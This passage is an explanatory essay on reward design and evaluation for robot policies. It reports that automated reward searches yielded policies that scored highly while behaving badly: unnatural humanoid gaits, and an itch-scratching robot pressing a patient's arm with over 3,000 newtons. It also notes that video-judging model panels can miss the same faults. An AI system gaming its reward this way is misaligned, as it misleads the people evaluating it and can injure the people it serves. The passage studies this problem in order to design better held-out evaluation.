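The trot results show why changing the model that judges the videos isn't enough. The panel gave *ROOT* 4.67 and an older method, Language to Rewards, 4.61, but they scored 86.8 and 9.8 per cent on a measure based on survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness. The panel and the search model use the same kind of evidence, so both can miss the same faults. Sadikoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the panel alone can't establish correct coordination. They also used the same tasks for the final tests as for the search, except for one trotting policy that they ran on a physical robot.

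*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides stronger evidence that a high benchmark score can hide bad behaviour. Two of its authors watched policies found by automated searches and rated whether each completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Of 67 policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

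Two raters can't establish how most people would judge subtle differences, but few would dispute that the force on the patient's arm was unacceptable. Human ratings can also miss faults. The raters' judgements of completion correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 for ordinary arm tasks but only 0.36 for assistive tasks, where success can depend on forces that a video doesn't show. A final evaluator therefore needs the relevant measurements as well as a separate judgement.

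The study also checked for overfitting in the design of its search methods. The researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and developed two new methods from the best one. These ranked first and second across 21 tasks, and the ranking held after they excluded all seven tasks used at any point in development. This shows that the methods work on tasks not used to develop them, but not that a particular reward works in environments outside the search, because each method searched for a new reward on every task.

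### A three-way split

These examples suggest giving training, selection and final evaluation separate functions or separate test conditions:

| Function | What it decides | Environments | How often developers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | How the policy changes as it learns | Training | At every step |
| Selection utility | Which rewards, settings and saved versions to keep | Selection families | As often as needed |
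| Final utility | Whether the chosen policy is good enough | Held-out families | Once |

The training reward can contain any shaping that helps and does not have to resemble an expert's reward. On tasks with robot arms and simple simulated bodies, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no correlation between a reward's similarity to the benchmark's reward and the success of the resulting policy.

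The selection and final utilities can use the same formula for arrivals, contacts and time. Testing on held-out families then removes the advantage of lucky episodes and shows whether the policy suits only the selection buildings. This testing can't reveal outcomes missing from the formula, so the final evaluation also needs evidence that was unavailable during the search, such as contact forces or reports from people who met the robot. The developers should still write down in advance how this evidence will affect the decision.

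A team developing a delivery robot might use eight buildings for training, four for selection and four for the final test. The team could tune freely with a noisy lidar in the selection buildings but keep glass doors for the final test. Randomly splitting episodes from all 16 buildings among the three sets would give a weaker test, because the policy would already have trained in every building.

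Using the final test "once" means that its results don't influence further development. If the robot fails at glass doors in the final test, the developers should fix the fault, but retraining the robot to do so turns the final buildings into selection buildings, so the next version needs new ones. Comparing two finished policies in the final test is also a mild form of selection. If both have a true success rate of 90 per cent and attempt 500 separate episodes each, the higher score will be about 0.8 percentage points too high on average. This error is small enough to accept if the developers report both results.

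Navigation research supports parts of this arrangement. Yokoyama and colleagues show that using separate buildings for selection and reporting is practical, and EvoNav shows that a search can raise success while worsening intrusion. The evidence for separate evaluators comes mainly from legged robots, humanoids and robot arms. The rule to use the final data only once comes from general machine learning practice, and its benefit in navigation depends on how many policies developers compare and how much the buildings differ. Developers could measure that benefit by publishing the chosen policy's scores in both the selection buildings and the held-out ones, along with the number of candidates they tried.
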